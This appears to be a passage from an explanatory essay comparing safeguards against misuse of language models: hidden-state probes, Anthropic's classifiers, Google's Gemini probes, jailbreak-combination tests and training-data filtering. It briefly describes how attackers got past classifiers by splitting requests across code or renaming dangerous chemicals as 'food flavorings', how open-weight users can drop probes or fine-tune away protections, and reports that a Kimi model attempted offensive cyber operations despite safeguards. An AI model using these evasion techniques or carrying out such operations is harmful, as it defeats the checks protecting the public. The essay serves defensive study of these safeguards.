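Once the weights are public, corruption has the advantage instead. Someone who runs the model themselves can leave out the code that applies the probe, which requires no skill and no further training of the model. Corruption is part of the weights, so it stays in every copy until someone removes it. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove it, but many people who download a model will never try.

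Zou and colleagues suggest that a provider use both detection and corruption as separate layers of defence. This seems sensible, though they did not test the combination.

### What Anthropic has tested

Anthropic's first system used separate language models instead of probes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that reads the user's input and another that reads the answer as the model writes it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

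Attackers found ways around it. Some hid a request in pieces across computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that its answers looked harmless to a classifier that checked them without the question. Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks the answer together with the input, but this increased the compute needed for the safeguards by another 50%.

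Probes need less computation than a separate classifier because they reuse hidden states the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

Their probe also deals with a problem in the training labels. A label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often starts with harmless words. Ordinary training penalises the probe for calling that opening harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and give most of the weight to the positions where the average is highest:

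L = Σ w_t × (ordinary loss at position t), where w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

Suppose the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −1 and 3. The weights are then 0.1%, 1.8% and 98.1%. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.07, compared with 1.79 if all positions counted equally, so low scores before the harm appears add almost nothing to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.0 instead of 1.13. This heavy penalty for one false alarm is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

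The attack success rate with this probe was about 1.4% on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break Claude's safeguards. That was nearly as low as the rate with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two kinds of classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

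In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The verdict depends on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. The second stage thus cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received. Users would not have tolerated a probe that stopped answers by itself at that threshold.

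The extra computation fell to about 1%, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. People made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous version. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

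Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its output. The attacks on circuit breakers and RMU show that text can change hidden states as an attacker wants, but the people who found that text had access to the model's weights. Someone who can only send messages to Claude has to search without seeing the hidden states or the probe's score, so Anthropic's argument is more convincing for a hosted model.

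### Google, OpenAI and the wider picture

Google provides the clearest account of probes used in a public product. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini. The probes in the study read only the user's input. Cyberattack misuse is hard for any detector to identify because a request to exploit a flaw can look much like a request to test for one.

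Long inputs caused the most trouble. If 10 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94, so a probe that averages over the prompt would miss the harmful part. Kramár and colleagues instead tried using the highest single score, or the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. Their best probes were about as accurate as a version of Gemini instructed to look for misuse, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of cases with the least decisive probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the error rate further, although the margins of error were wide.

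The new designs did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also screens content in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and a second classifier, which takes more compute, examines the flagged content. Cunningham and colleagues don't say that either classifier reads hidden states.

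Outside advice points in the same direction. In Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI recommends several layers of protection:

- monitoring the model's reasoning before it answers
- monitoring its internal states with probes or similar classifiers
- independent filters on inputs and outputs
- training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's
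- testing with combinations of jailbreaks, since these often work better than single ones

The documented practice in 2025 and 2026 is to detect harmful content and block it. Corrupting hidden states is not on the list, and none of the documents from Anthropic and Google report using it in a released product. Cunningham and colleagues mention circuit breakers only as related research. Companies don't publish everything about how they train models, so one of them may corrupt hidden states without saying so.

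That practice has had uneven results. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques. Against Grok 4.5, 63 combinations worked on at least three quarters of the requests in at least one dangerous subject, and 18 did against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None did against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even after the team added 500 combinations chosen by an expert. None of the attacks adapted to the model's answers, so these results are not evidence that Claude or GPT would withstand a persistent attacker. Gemini's result suggests that a company can deploy probes and still leave large gaps, though the test can't show which safeguards were active.

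### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on detectors, because users can switch them off. They can instead remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list based on hazardous biology papers, or 8 to 9% of all documents. In another version, a small classifier restored some harmless documents late in training. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computing power and caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

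The filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning on hazardous biology than models with circuit breakers. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breakers, but it didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. We would expect this if circuit breakers block access to knowledge that is still in the weights and filtering keeps that knowledge out of the weights.

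Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing. To better measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options side by side. Circuit breakers did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but slightly worse when the options weren't shown side by side.

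A user can get around filtering by supplying the missing information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from the abstracts of research papers, then gave the tested models each question along with the passage that contained its answer. The filtered models did well, but models with circuit breakers did not, probably because the passage itself triggered the scrambling. Combining filtering with circuit breakers also gave better protection against prompts with worked examples and against attacks on hidden states.

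Circuit breakers add some protection to filtering, but an attacker with the weights can remove it. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the passages, every defence failed. The damage from this attack may be limited, since someone who already has the right passage can read it without a model's help. A capable model could still explain the passage or fill in what it leaves out, and multiple-choice questions don't measure that kind of help.

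Filtering also works better for facts than for skills. A model that has never read about a particular virus can't easily work out its properties, but a model that is good at programming already has much of what it needs to attack software. The Chinese company Moonshot faced this problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. NIST, the US standards agency, had reported that the previous model, Kimi K3, attempted offensive cyber operations despite its safeguards in tests by the British and American governments.

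AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from both the training texts and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding. On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81.0% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts, so its failure rate was twice as high (19% versus 9.5%). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%. The gain from the new model's general progress was therefore several times larger than the reduction from filtering.

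Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The unfiltered version would have exceeded the 85.7% that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had scored on the same test, but the released version did not.
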